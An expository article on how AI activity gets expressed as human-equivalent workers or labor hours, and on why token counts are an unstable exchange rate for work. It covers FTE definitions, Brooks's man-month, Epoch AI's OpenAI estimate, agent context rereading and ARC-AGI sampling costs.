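# Human-equivalent workers and labor hours as units of AI output

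## What a worker-equivalent figure claims

A worker-equivalent figure expresses an amount of AI activity as a number of people, or as hours or days of human labor. AI companies, forecasters and reporters use such figures because technical units of AI activity mean little to most readers, while nearly everyone has a rough sense of what a colleague gets done in a day. But "worker" can stand for several different quantities, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

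Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated from 2025 data that OpenAI had the hardware to deploy about 7 million "digital workers". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the chips available around 2027 could run perhaps 100 million automated researchers.

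These figures measure different things and do not belong on one scale. Epoch AI estimated how much AI a company's existing chips could run, on tasks that AI could already do. Aschenbrenner estimated the same for chips and a model that did not yet exist, and assumed the model could do a researcher's whole job. OpenAI's ratio is the only one of the three that records something that happened. It compares how long the company's agents ran with how long its people worked. The ratio is easy to misread, and Jungco (2026) remarked in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the 3.1 may sound like roughly three additional researchers.

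### Tokens, copies and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces averaging about three quarters of an English word. Inference is running a trained model to get output. A copy is one running instance of the model. A company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and can start or stop them at will. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, so it can take many steps on a task without new human instructions. Agents can also start other agents, which is one reason a count of agents is not very informative. OpenAI's count of simultaneous agents includes both the agents a researcher launched and the "subagents" those agents launched.

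A worker-equivalent figure usually compares AI output with the full-time equivalent (FTE), the amount of work one person does on a standard full-time schedule.

### What the full-time equivalent is for

The United States government officially defines FTE employment as the regular hours that employees worked, excluding overtime and holiday work, divided by the number of compensable hours in the fiscal year. The definition appears in OMB's *Estimating Employment Levels and the Employment Summary (Schedule Q)* (2025), part of the White House budget office's instructions to federal agencies. For fiscal years 2025 to 2027, the number of compensable hours is 2,088, based on 261 eight-hour weekdays. Agencies may instead use 26 two-week pay periods, which gives 2,080. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has also used 2,080 (40 hours times 52 weeks) in a survey.

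The unit is older than this wording. The St. Louis Fed's *Full-time Equivalent Employees* series, from the US national accounts, goes back to 1929, though the term may be newer. Congress used the unit in the *Federal Employees Part-Time Career Employment Act of 1978*, which was meant to get agencies to offer more part-time careers. Many agencies had a limit on how many staff they could have, and if the limit counted heads, a half-time clerk used up a whole place. The Act therefore required agencies to count each part-time employee as a fraction of a 40-hour week, starting in October 1980. Under *Effect on employment ceilings* (1982), in the Code of Federal Regulations, two employees who each work twenty hours a week count as one.

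The full-time equivalent (FTE) adds up the hours of people on unequal schedules. When those people could do the same work, the total is a fair guide to how much work an office can get through. The FTE has no use where schedules do not differ, and OMB tells agencies not to compute it for active-duty military personnel because they are always full-time.

The definition of an FTE does not refer to output. An employee on approved sick leave still counts, because leave is included in the hours. UNCTAD's *Employed in R&D in FTE* measure divides the hours spent on research and development by the hours people conventionally work, so the result does not depend on whether the research succeeds. An FTE can also combine people with different skills. A half-time accountant and a half-time electrician make one FTE on the payroll, but the firm does not have the equivalent of a full-time accountant.

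The same OMB instructions include a calculation that is closer to the AI figures but uses a different denominator. To find how many people a workload needs, OMB asks agencies to divide by the hours employees are actually available, excluding leave, training and other non-work time. If those take 300 hours of the year, the divisor falls from 2,088 to 1,788 and the answer rises by about 17 percent. More importantly, the calculation works only because the agency already knows roughly how many hours its employees need for each unit of their work, which is the quantity in dispute for AI.

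### Brooks and the man-month

Even for people, output does not depend on hours in any simple way. The classic statement of the problem is *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975). Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, criticized software managers' practice of estimating projects in man-months, where one man-month is the work of one person for one month. He granted that cost varies as the number of people times the number of months, but argued that progress does not.

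People and months trade off against each other, on his account, only when workers can split a task without having to communicate. Reaping wheat and picking cotton qualify. At the opposite extreme are tasks whose steps must follow one another, where extra people make no difference to the date; his example was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women one assigns. Much of debugging is like that. In between lies work that a team can divide but must then coordinate, and here Brooks identified two costs. Each newcomer needs training, which grows in line with the number of workers. And if each part of the work needs separate coordination with each other part, the effort grows as

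*n*(*n* − 1)/2

where *n* is the number of workers. Three people have three pairs to keep in step, four people have six, and a hundred have 4,950.

Brooks gave an example in which a manager assigns a 12 man-month project to three people for four months, and the first of four milestones takes two months instead of one. Assuming that only this first part was misjudged, nine man-months of work remain with two months to do it, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, which uses up three unplanned man-months. The team also has to redivide the work among five people instead of three, and loses some of what it had done. By the end of the third month, more than seven man-months of work remain for five people with one month left. The project is as late as it would have been with the original three. Brooks drew from this what he called Brooks's Law, that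 adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he warned that he was oversimplifying outrageously.

It is unclear how far the objection applies to AI. Aschenbrenner argues that a laboratory could train one automated researcher on its methods and then copy it, and that the copies could share context far more fully than human colleagues can. If so, adding AI workers would take little extra training and less coordination than adding people. Copying helps less with steps that must happen in sequence, because an experiment that needs a week of computation takes a week however many agents are waiting for the result.

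### From tokens to workers

Most estimates of AI populations come from one division:

AI workers = AI tokens per day ÷ tokens per worker-day

Suppose a company's models generate 8 billion tokens a day. If an estimator counts 200,000 tokens as one person's working day, the company has 40,000 AI workers. If the estimator counts 4 million tokens as a working day, it has 2,000. The AI is the same in both cases. The estimates differ only in their exchange rate, which is the number of tokens the estimator counts as equal to one human hour.

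The token count in the numerator can come from usage records or be estimated from the number of chips the company has. The chip estimate requires assumptions about how much computation each token takes, how much of the time the chips are busy, and how many of them the company reserves for training and experiments. Either way, every token counts equally, whether it is part of an abandoned attempt or a finished program.

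The denominator of a worker-equivalent figure depends on the choice of person, task and method. One method estimates how many tokens a human reads, thinks and writes in a day, and assumes that a human token and an AI token accomplish the same amount. Another counts the tokens an AI spends on tasks that take humans a known amount of time, and assumes that the sampled tasks resemble the rest of the work. Epoch AI combined the two methods, so its range of uncertainty is very wide.

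A worker-equivalent figure also depends on the length of the assumed workday. Epoch AI assumes eight hours. Aschenbrenner's 100 million human-equivalent researchers run "day and night", or 8,760 hours a year each, which is about 4.2 times the 2,088 hours in OMB's federal FTE.

The division also assumes that whoever runs the AI can move tokens freely from one task to another and that twice the tokens do twice the work. Brooks held that the equivalent assumption about workers is true only of tasks like reaping wheat, which can be split among people who don't need to communicate.

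### Four claims in the same words

A statement that an AI does the work of so many people can mean any of the following:

- **Capacity figure:** how many workers' worth of AI a given stock of chips could run.
- **Running time:** how long agents actually ran, often divided by an eight-hour day to give agent-workdays.
- **Credited hours:** the time a qualified person would have needed for the tasks the AI completed.
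- **Replaced labor:** the human hours no longer needed to produce the same final output at the same quality.

In a hypothetical example, a small software firm used a coding agent for one working day. The chips set aside for the agent could generate 8 million tokens in 24 hours, and the firm counted 100,000 tokens as one human hour, or 800,000 as a human workday. The agent ran for 12 hours and spent much of that time waiting for test programs to finish. It failed two of its five tasks, which went back to the firm's engineer. Its work on the other three passed the tests, and those tasks would have taken the engineer three hours, two hours and one hour. The one-hour task was a chart that nobody would have bothered to make without the agent. The engineer spent half an hour writing instructions, an hour and a half reading the results of all five tasks, and an hour fixing a mistake that the tests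 had missed.

| Claim | Calculation | Result in eight-hour worker-days |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity figure | 8,000,000 ÷ 800,000 | 10 |
| Running time | 12 ÷ 8 | 1.5 |
| Credited hours | (3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 8 | 0.75 |
| Replaced labor | (3 + 2 − 3) ÷ 8 | 0.25 |

Each of these figures correctly describes the same day, though the largest is forty times the smallest. They can come in a different order. For example, an agent that finishes a four-hour task in ten minutes is credited with more hours than it ran. If repairs had taken three more hours that day, replaced labor would have been negative, and the firm would have done better without the agent.

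Working out running time from capacity requires usage records, because chips can sit idle and a firm may not have enough suitable tasks or enough people to assign them. Epoch AI said its estimate did not mean that OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million employees. Usage records can also be incomplete, and OpenAI notes that its measures cover most, but not all, coding-agent use.

Calculating credited hours also requires checking whether each task succeeded and estimating how long a specified person would have taken. Running time is a poor substitute for either. If a new model does the same tasks in half the time, running time falls by half even though the work is the same. An agent that repeats a failing step all night adds to the total. The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays is not adjusted for success.

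Evidence for replaced labor is the hardest to get because it requires a comparison with how the same output would have been made without the AI. This means knowing what people would have produced anyway, whether the AI's version is as good, and how much human time went into instructing, checking and repairing. In a long process, it also means tracing the saving through to the end product. OpenAI expects research progress probably will not keep pace with its measures of agent use, since research has many potential bottlenecks.

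Even a real saving of labor may not finish a project sooner. The hypothetical firm saved two hours of its engineer's time, but if its next release depends on a test that takes all night to run, the release will come out no sooner. This is Brooks's distinction between cost and progress, and it applies to all four quantities, however carefully each is measured.

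## How many tokens make a human hour

People have estimated how many AI tokens equal a human hour in three ways. Some count the words a person types, reads or thinks in an hour. Others count the tokens a model uses on a task that takes a person a known amount of time. Still others compare the computing power of AI chips with an estimate of the human brain's. The estimates range from a few thousand to about 36 million tokens per hour.

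### Counting words

People type about 52 words a minute on average and read about 238. Aschenbrenner put a person's internal monologue at 100 tokens a minute. Tom Davidson, who studied the pace of AI progress at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used 10 tokens a second, a generous allowance for a person's writing, speaking and thinking combined. He has also given the figure as 10 words a second, which is a third higher. Epoch AI used 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought.

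At three quarters of a word per token, these rates convert as follows:

| Basis | Rate | Tokens per hour | Tokens per eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 words a minute | 4,160 | 33,000 |
| Internal monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 100 tokens a minute | 6,000 | 48,000 |
| Reading | 238 words a minute | 19,040 | 152,000 |
| Thinking (Epoch AI) | 380 words a minute | 30,400 | 243,000 |
| Writing, speaking and thinking (Davidson) | 10 tokens a second | 36,000 | 288,000 |

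The highest rate is almost nine times the lowest, mostly because the rows describe different activities. Epoch AI considered counting only spoken and written words, but decided against it because people think much more than they speak or write. That seems right, but it makes the estimate depend on thinking, which is the hardest of these activities to observe.

### How fast people talk to themselves

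Psychologists' estimates of the speed of inner speech vary widely. Korba (1990), in *The Rate of Inner Speech*, had volunteers solve verbal problems silently while electrodes recorded the faint muscle activity of speech. The volunteers then reported the clipped inner speech they had used and expanded it into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. Korba counted the words in the full statements and calculated a rate equivalent to more than 4,000 words a minute. That would be 320,000 tokens an hour, about ten times the rate Epoch AI chose.

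Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, got a very different result. They asked 20 adults to produce the first sentence that came to mind, sometimes aloud and sometimes silently. Inner speech was only slightly faster. Brock (2008), in *The Rate of Inner Speech*, a master's thesis that Netsell supervised, had found no significant difference in a similar test; some participants were quicker silently and others quicker aloud. In both studies, participants timed themselves by pressing keys, and Netsell and colleagues wrote that the method needed physical measurements to validate it.

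These findings conflict less than they appear to. People can talk faster in their heads than aloud because they don't have to move their tongues, or because they leave out most of the words. Netsell's participants spoke whole sentences inwardly, so they could gain speed only from not moving their tongues. Korba's figure includes the words that volunteers had left out and supplied afterwards. Whether to count those words depends on the purpose of the estimate, and someone estimating how many tokens "equal" an hour of thought could defend either choice.

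How often people use inner speech matters as much as how fast it runs. In Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue*, Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, who has studied inner experience for decades, says that almost everybody wrongly believes they have inner speech all the time. In his field's main method, participants carry a beeper that goes off at random, note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and discuss it in a detailed interview. According to *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*, a blog post that tries to count all the language in a person's day, inner speech occurs in only 20 to 23 percent of the sampled moments, with large differences between people.

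The same post converts one experiment's results to about 260 words a minute of active inner speech. If someone speaks inwardly at that rate 23 percent of the time, the average is about 60 words a minute, or 4,800 tokens an hour. This is close to the typing rate and less than a sixth of what Epoch AI assumed. The sampling covered everyday life, though, and people may talk to themselves more when working on a hard problem.

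Some researchers measure human thought in bits, the basic unit of information in computing, instead of words. According to Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister used results on behavior such as reading, writing, playing video games and solving Rubik's Cubes to calculate that humans think at about 10 bits a second. Converting this into tokens per human hour would require assuming how many bits of useful information an AI token carries, which is about as hard to settle as the original question.

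### What a word rate could measure

Even a perfect measurement of inner speech would not show how much work a person does, partly because much thought is not in words. Two programmers might talk to themselves at the same speed all day while only one of them fixes the fault. A mathematician may spend a week on a proof that takes up half a page. For most jobs the product is a working program, a diagnosis or a decision, and the words in the worker's head are a byproduct.

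Using a word rate also assumes that a person's token and a model's token accomplish the same amount. There is no general reason they should, and the error can go in either direction. Epoch AI gives the example of translation, where GPT-5, the OpenAI model in its estimate, needs far fewer tokens than a human's thinking time would suggest. Suppose a translator takes an hour to translate a 400-word passage, and a model produces an equally good version in about 530 tokens. At 30,400 tokens an hour, the word rate would count this as about one minute of human work.

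Counting everything a person reads and hears gives an even worse measure of labor. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* gives an upper estimate of 381,000 tokens a day for someone whose job involves a lot of language. That total includes 26,000 words a day of song lyrics, about twice as many as an average person speaks. Including lyrics is reasonable for the post's purpose, which is to compare a human life with the amount of text a model can take in, but they don't belong in a measure of labor.

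A typing rate gives the number of typists needed to produce a given amount of text, and a reading rate gives the number of people needed to read it. Neither gives the number of people whose work the agents do. The reading figure may still matter to anyone who has to supervise agents. If a company's agents write 152 million tokens a day, the company needs about a thousand people reading for eight hours to get through it all once.

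### Counting tokens on tasks of known length

The task-based method starts from a finished piece of work, such as a debugged program, and compares the tokens an AI uses to produce it with the hours a human needs. Because both figures refer to the same product, the method doesn't require estimating the value of a thought.

Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens per hour of human work on tasks from METR, a research organization that compares how long software-related tasks take skilled people with whether AI models can complete them. This is about 3 to 33 times the 30,400 tokens per hour given by the word-based method. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) equates hundreds of thousands of tokens with a workweek of his own time, and millions with several months. GPT-5 could use as many tokens on a one-hour METR task as he equated with a workweek.

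The task-based rate is the best of the three for measuring how much work a model does, but it covers only the tasks and the model that the estimator sampled. METR's tasks come mainly from software, where AI is unusually strong. Epoch AI calculated the tokens for a workday by multiplying the tokens for one hour by eight, which treats a day's work as eight separate one-hour tasks. A single eight-hour task probably needs more planning and backtracking, so it may use more than eight times the tokens. Some tasks have no exchange rate at all, because the model fails them however many tokens it uses.

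### An estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI applied these exchange rates to OpenAI. It first estimated the company's daily token count, once from its chips and once from its users.

Using reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet, the analysts estimated that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. They assumed that about 44 percent of this, or 480,000 chips, was available for running models. They also assumed that the chips achieved only 5 to 30 percent of their theoretical speed, which gave about 10^25 FLOP a day. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Generating a token takes about two FLOP for each of the model's active parameters, the learned numbers it uses for that token. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, so the analysts guessed that it had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. At that size, each token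 takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and the chips could generate about 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The user-based calculation started from 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, which the analysts projected would rise to 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens a message, ChatGPT would generate 16 trillion tokens a day. The analysts added 25% for outside developers who pay to use OpenAI's models, which brought the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two calculations gave a median of about 19 trillion a day.

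They then divided by tokens per worker-day:

| Method | Tokens per worker-day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Words (380 a minute) | 240,000 | about 80 million |
| Tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI combined the methods because an AI token may be worth more or less than a human one, depending on the task. It reported a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The low end is less than a fifth of the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, and the high end is more than twice the number of full-time workers in the United States.

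Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 7 million workers gives about 2.7 million tokens per worker-day, or 340,000 per hour. That is near the middle of the task-based range on a logarithmic scale. The METR tasks alone would therefore have produced an estimate close to 7 million, and the word-based method seems to matter mainly for the upper part of the interval. This makes the estimate more credible, because a word rate is a poor measure of work. But it also makes the estimate depend heavily on software tasks, while by the analysts' figures four fifths of the tokens came from ChatGPT conversations, many of which nobody would have paid a worker to have.

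The estimate of 80 million workers depends heavily on the assumed rate of inner speech. The same 19 trillion tokens would equal about 500 million workers at the average of 60 words a minute, but about 7.4 million at Korba's 4,000. The second number agrees with the median only by coincidence, since the length of a volunteer's expanded report is unrelated to the number of tokens GPT-5 uses to debug a program.

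### Dividing by the brain

The brain-based method calculates the number of human-equivalent workers without counting tokens, by dividing the available computing power by an estimate of a human brain's computing power. The usual estimate comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, but he warned that the software might be very hard to create.

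For comparison, Epoch AI also estimated the number of workers from the computing power of the human brain. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP a second uses 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in 24 hours. Dividing 10^25 FLOP by that gives about 116,000 workers, which the analysts rounded to 100,000. They described this as around 500 times smaller than their own estimate, but that estimate was 7 million, which is only 70 times larger. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million. The subtitle of *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) also refers to "tens of millions of digital workers", so both figures may be left over from an earlier version of the estimate.

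The comparison also uses two different workday lengths. The token-based methods count an eight-hour day as one worker, while the brain calculation assumes each brain works around the clock. If each brain also works eight hours a day, the same chips support about 350,000 workers, and the gap falls from 70 times to about 20 times.

The brain-based method can also be expressed in tokens per hour. An hour at 10^15 FLOP a second is 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, enough for GPT-5 to generate 6 to 36 million tokens at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. On the METR tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, which is much less computation than a brain does in an hour by Carlsmith's figure.

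That makes Carlsmith's figure a poor divisor for current AI, though it doesn't refute him, since he was asking how much computation would be enough for everything a brain can do. Because the method is based only on chips, a company that replaced GPT-5 with a much weaker model would have as many "workers" as before. The method makes more sense for future systems that can do everything a person can, while nobody has one to test, but it still relies on their software being about as efficient as the brain.

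### Estimates for agents in 2026

By 2026, agents were running for hours at a time, and new estimates based their rates for converting tokens to human hours on working agents. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, defines a digital employee as an agent that generates 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. That is 360,000 tokens an hour, 2.88 million in an eight-hour day and 57.6 million in a month of 160 hours.

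The daily figure is very close to the 2.7 million implied by Epoch AI's median, but it means something different. 01.me counts each hour an agent runs as an hour of work, without measuring how long a person would take to do the same work, so its exchange rate is the speed of the model. By the post's figures, a server with eight chips delivers 1,500 tokens a second and supports 15 employees. If each agent ran twice as fast and the server's total stayed the same, the server would support only seven or eight, although it would be doing just as much work.

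The post later corrects for part of this. It estimates that the world's chips could support 6.8 million digital employees, and that on code and documents each might produce 10 to 100 times as much as a person without AI, which would make them worth 68 to 680 million people. On tasks that involve clicking through ordinary desktop software, it estimates that an agent does no better than a person. The larger figures depend mostly on the multiplier of 10 to 100, which the post does not derive from measured task times.

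SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, published figures in 2026 that come closer to the task-based method. It listed work its analysts had given to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, such as turning spreadsheets into dashboards and building financial models, and compared the cost of the tokens with that of human labor. Very roughly, the agents used $7 to $30 of tokens to do eight hours of an analyst's work. SemiAnalysis put the average price at about $1 per million tokens, which comes to 7 to 30 million tokens per workday, or about 0.9 to 3.8 million per hour. These were real jobs that the firm wanted done, but it had found that agents could do them, and harder work might take many more tokens.

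The SemiAnalysis figures for an agent's workday are several times higher than 01.me's assumption, but they include the tokens the model reads. 01.me counts only what the model writes, on the grounds that rereading costs almost nothing. An agent rereads the record of its work at nearly every step, and in SemiAnalysis's use of a coding agent, the model read about 300 tokens for each one it wrote. If that ratio also held for the analysts' tasks, the agents wrote about 23,000 to 100,000 tokens per workday, less than half of what Epoch AI assigned to a person thinking at 380 words a minute.

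An exchange rate therefore works only with a token total that counts the same kinds of tokens. Epoch AI checked its 19 trillion generated tokens against a report that Google's models had processed 980 trillion tokens in a month, more than 30 trillion a day. If a total like Google's includes the text that models read, dividing it by a rate for written tokens would count the reading as extra workers. With agents like those at SemiAnalysis, this would overstate the number of workers about 300-fold.

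## Why token counts are an unstable measure of work

Converting tokens to hours works only if the same piece of work takes about the same number of tokens each time, and often it doesn't. The count depends on how the model splits text, whether the total includes text the model reads, how long the user lets the model think, and how many attempts it makes, and partly on chance. Some of these factors change the total by a third and others by a factor of more than a hundred, even when the work is the same.

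### Tokenizers

A tokenizer is software that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. Developers build their own, so the same page can be 500 tokens for one model and 600 for another.

A developer can also change tokenizers between two versions of a model. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, and said that the same input could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, adapted a counting tool so that anyone could compare the two versions' token counts for the same text. The price per token stayed the same, so a higher token count meant a higher bill. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, looked at usage that had moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many developers' models. Costs rose by 12 to 27 percent, except on short prompts.

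If the hypothetical company with 40,000 AI workers switched to a tokenizer that produced 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text, its count would rise to 54,000 workers even though the AI did no more work.

### Reading and rereading

A model's input is the text it reads, and its output is the text it writes, including the reasoning tokens it generates while working toward an answer. Some of the input is cached, which means the system has already processed it and saved the intermediate results, so the model can reuse it with little new computation.

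Cached input matters most for agents, because a language model keeps no memory between calls. Whenever an agent takes a step, such as opening a file or running a test, its software usually resends the whole history to the model, including the instructions, the files the agent has opened and its earlier messages. *TokenCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting agents' token use, points out that anything a step adds to the history makes every later call longer.

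Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. On each turn it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of results, so the history grows by 2,000. Over *n* turns it reads

10,000*n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. The second term contains the same expression that Brooks used for pairs of workers, and it soon outgrows everything else:

| Turns | Written | Read for the first time | Reread | Total |
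|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 23,500 | 166,500 | 195,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 38,500 | 541,500 | 590,000 |
| 40 | 20,000 | 68,500 | 1,891,500 | 1,980,000 |
| 80 | 40,000 | 128,500 | 6,991,500 | 7,160,000 |

Going from 20 turns to 40 doubles the number of tokens the agent writes but multiplies the total token count by 3.4. At 40 turns, about 96 percent of the tokens are text that the model had already read or written.

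Real agents look much like this. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model, 2,700 times on five software-repair tasks. The median run took between 12 and 38 turns, depending on the task. Output made up 2.7 percent of the tokens, and 96.3 percent of the input came from the cache, so about 94 percent of all tokens were cached input. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed recorded coding sessions from their own firm, SemiAnalysis, on another open-weight model. The median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

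Rereading also explains why token totals are so much larger for agents than for chatbots. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a conversation about code. They say input grows exponentially, but when each turn adds about the same number of tokens, as in the example, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

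The total also depends on how the agent's software divides up the job. One agent taking 40 turns would use 1.98 million tokens. Four agents taking 10 turns each, all starting from the same 10,000 tokens, would write as much but use 780,000 in total. Coding agents already start short-lived subagents with a fresh history, and some software replaces a long history with a summary when the context window fills up.

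Counting only output would avoid most of this, but companies often publish a single total. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion input and output tokens in a month. The analysts assumed 25 input tokens for each output token, which gave about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Elsewhere in the article they used ratios of 8 to 1 for general queries and 128 to 1 for long agentic requests, which would have given 2.6 million and about 180,000. At 2.7 million tokens per worker-day, the rate implied by Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, each Meta employee would have had about one digital worker under the first of these ratios and a fifteenth of one under the second.

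### Effort and instructions

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. In Smékal's experiment, moving Kimi K3 from low to maximum effort multiplied the cost of a task by 3.6 to 6.5, and cost tracked token use closely. The agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98 percent of the time across all settings, so low effort can't have been much worse on those four. Maximum effort had few failures to prevent here, though it may well be worth paying for on harder tasks.

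Users don't always choose the effort setting. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it raised the default effort in its coding agent, Claude Code, to a new level just below the maximum. Such a change can alter the token totals of thousands of firms even when their employees ask for the same work as the week before.

Token counts also depend on how much detail the instructions give. Smékal wrote a detailed specification for each task, then cut it down to a short description of what the user wanted. With the short description, spending rose by about 30 percent on average, by 13 percent on one task and by 115 percent on another. When the instructions contained the finished repair and the agent only had to apply it, spending fell to between 5 and 19 percent of its level with the full specification. A low token count can therefore mean that the model was efficient or that someone else had already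 done most of the work.

### 170 times the tokens

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 gave the clearest example of how far repeated attempts can push up a count. ARC-AGI-1 is a test made of small grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the organization behind the test tried a preview of o3 on 100 private tasks at two levels of computation, with 6 samples and with 1,024. A sample is one attempt by the model at the problem. The last column below converts the tokens at 340,000 an hour, the middle of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI:

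| Samples | Tokens for 100 tasks | Score | Human hours at a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | about 100 |
| 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | about 16,800 |

Converting tokens to hours at a fixed rate gives 170 times as much labor for a score 12 points higher. The additional 16,700 hours equal about eight years of full-time work, for solving roughly twelve more puzzles. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, which suggests each one took them minutes.

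These token counts are totals for the whole set, although at least one online commenter has quoted them as tokens per task. At ARC Prize's price of $80 per million tokens, 33.5 million tokens cost $2,680 and 5.7 billion cost $456,000, which are exactly the costs it lists for all 100 tasks. Each task therefore took about 335,000 tokens in the smaller run and 57 million in the larger one. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the larger run used more because the model made 171 times as many attempts, not because it thought for longer on each one.

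The token count is no guide to credited hours, because a qualified person would need the same time for the puzzle however often the model tried it. It is a reasonable guide to how much activity took place, since an employer who had a thousand people each try the same puzzle would have to pay for all of their time. An estimator cannot correct for sampling with a standard discount. On a separate set of 400 public tasks, the same increase in samples multiplied the tokens by 86, and the score rose from 82.8 to 91.5 percent.

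### Different runs of the same task

The same agent can use very different numbers of tokens each time it attempts the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each of eight models four times on every task in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software bugs with tests for the fixes. The highest token count among the four runs was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest.

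Smékal found a typical spread of 1.34 among repeated runs. If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the runs would fall within a factor of 1.34 of the median. The two results are consistent, although this one sounds much steadier, because with a spread of 1.34 the largest of four runs would usually be about 1.8 times the smallest.

The extra tokens did little to improve accuracy. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each task by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Models also tended to use more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them could solve than on the 230 that all of them solved. For Kimi K2, an older relative of Kimi K3, the difference was about 2 million tokens a task. A fixed exchange rate between tokens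 and human labor would therefore generally credit an agent with more labor for failing than for succeeding.

Tasks that take people longer don't reliably use more tokens. Bai and colleagues compared token use on SWE-bench Verified with the benchmark's developer estimates of how long each repair would take a professional. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. About 7 percent of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11 percent of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. This mismatch is a bigger problem for converting tokens to hours than variation between runs, because averaging many runs of each task would not remove it.

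### Newer models

In evidence from 2025 and 2026, newer models sometimes used fewer tokens and sometimes more, which makes an exchange rate between tokens and work harder to correct. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed its predecessor while generating fewer tokens. Tunguz, an investor who collected several such comparisons on his blog, lists Opus 4.5 as using 76 percent fewer tokens than the cheaper Claude Sonnet for the same outcome, Gemini 3 as using 74 percent fewer than Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5.4 as using 25 percent fewer than GPT-5.2. He also lists Opus 4.7 as using 47 percent more than Opus 4.6, which he attributes to the new tokenizer. His numbers come from different sources, so they don't form a series, and I would not put much weight on any one of them.

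Anthropic gives a different account of Opus 4.7, saying that the model thinks more at higher effort levels, particularly on later turns, but that its token use on an internal coding evaluation improved at every effort level. Both accounts could be right, because a new tokenizer can split the same text into more tokens while the model needs less text to finish a task. A customer with long documents and simple questions would see mostly the first effect.

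Token use also differs between models of about the same age. On the SWE-bench tasks, Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the ranking held on the tasks that every model solved. An estimator who applied GPT-5's ratio of tokens to labor hours to Sonnet 4.5 would therefore credit Sonnet 4.5 with more human-equivalent workers for the same tasks.

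When a newer model uses fewer tokens for the same work, converting tokens to workers at the old rate makes the efficiency gain look like a loss of labor. If GPT-5.4 really needed 25 percent fewer tokens for the same tasks, a company that switched to it and changed nothing else would appear to have lost a quarter of its AI workforce.

### Reasoning tokens that customers can't count

Providers often charge for reasoning tokens while showing customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. Customers can check the token count of visible text with a suitable tool, but they must rely on the provider's count for hidden reasoning. A provider that charges by the token has a reason to inflate its counts, though this is not evidence that any provider does. An outsider could not easily distinguish inflation or a change in accounting from additional work.

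Response time gives a partial check on token counts. If one copy of a model writes at most 100 tokens a second, it can't have written more than 6,000 tokens for a reply that took a minute. But the check fails when several copies work at once. In the larger test of o3, each task took 13.8 minutes and 57 million tokens, or nearly 69,000 tokens a second, so the samples must have run in parallel.

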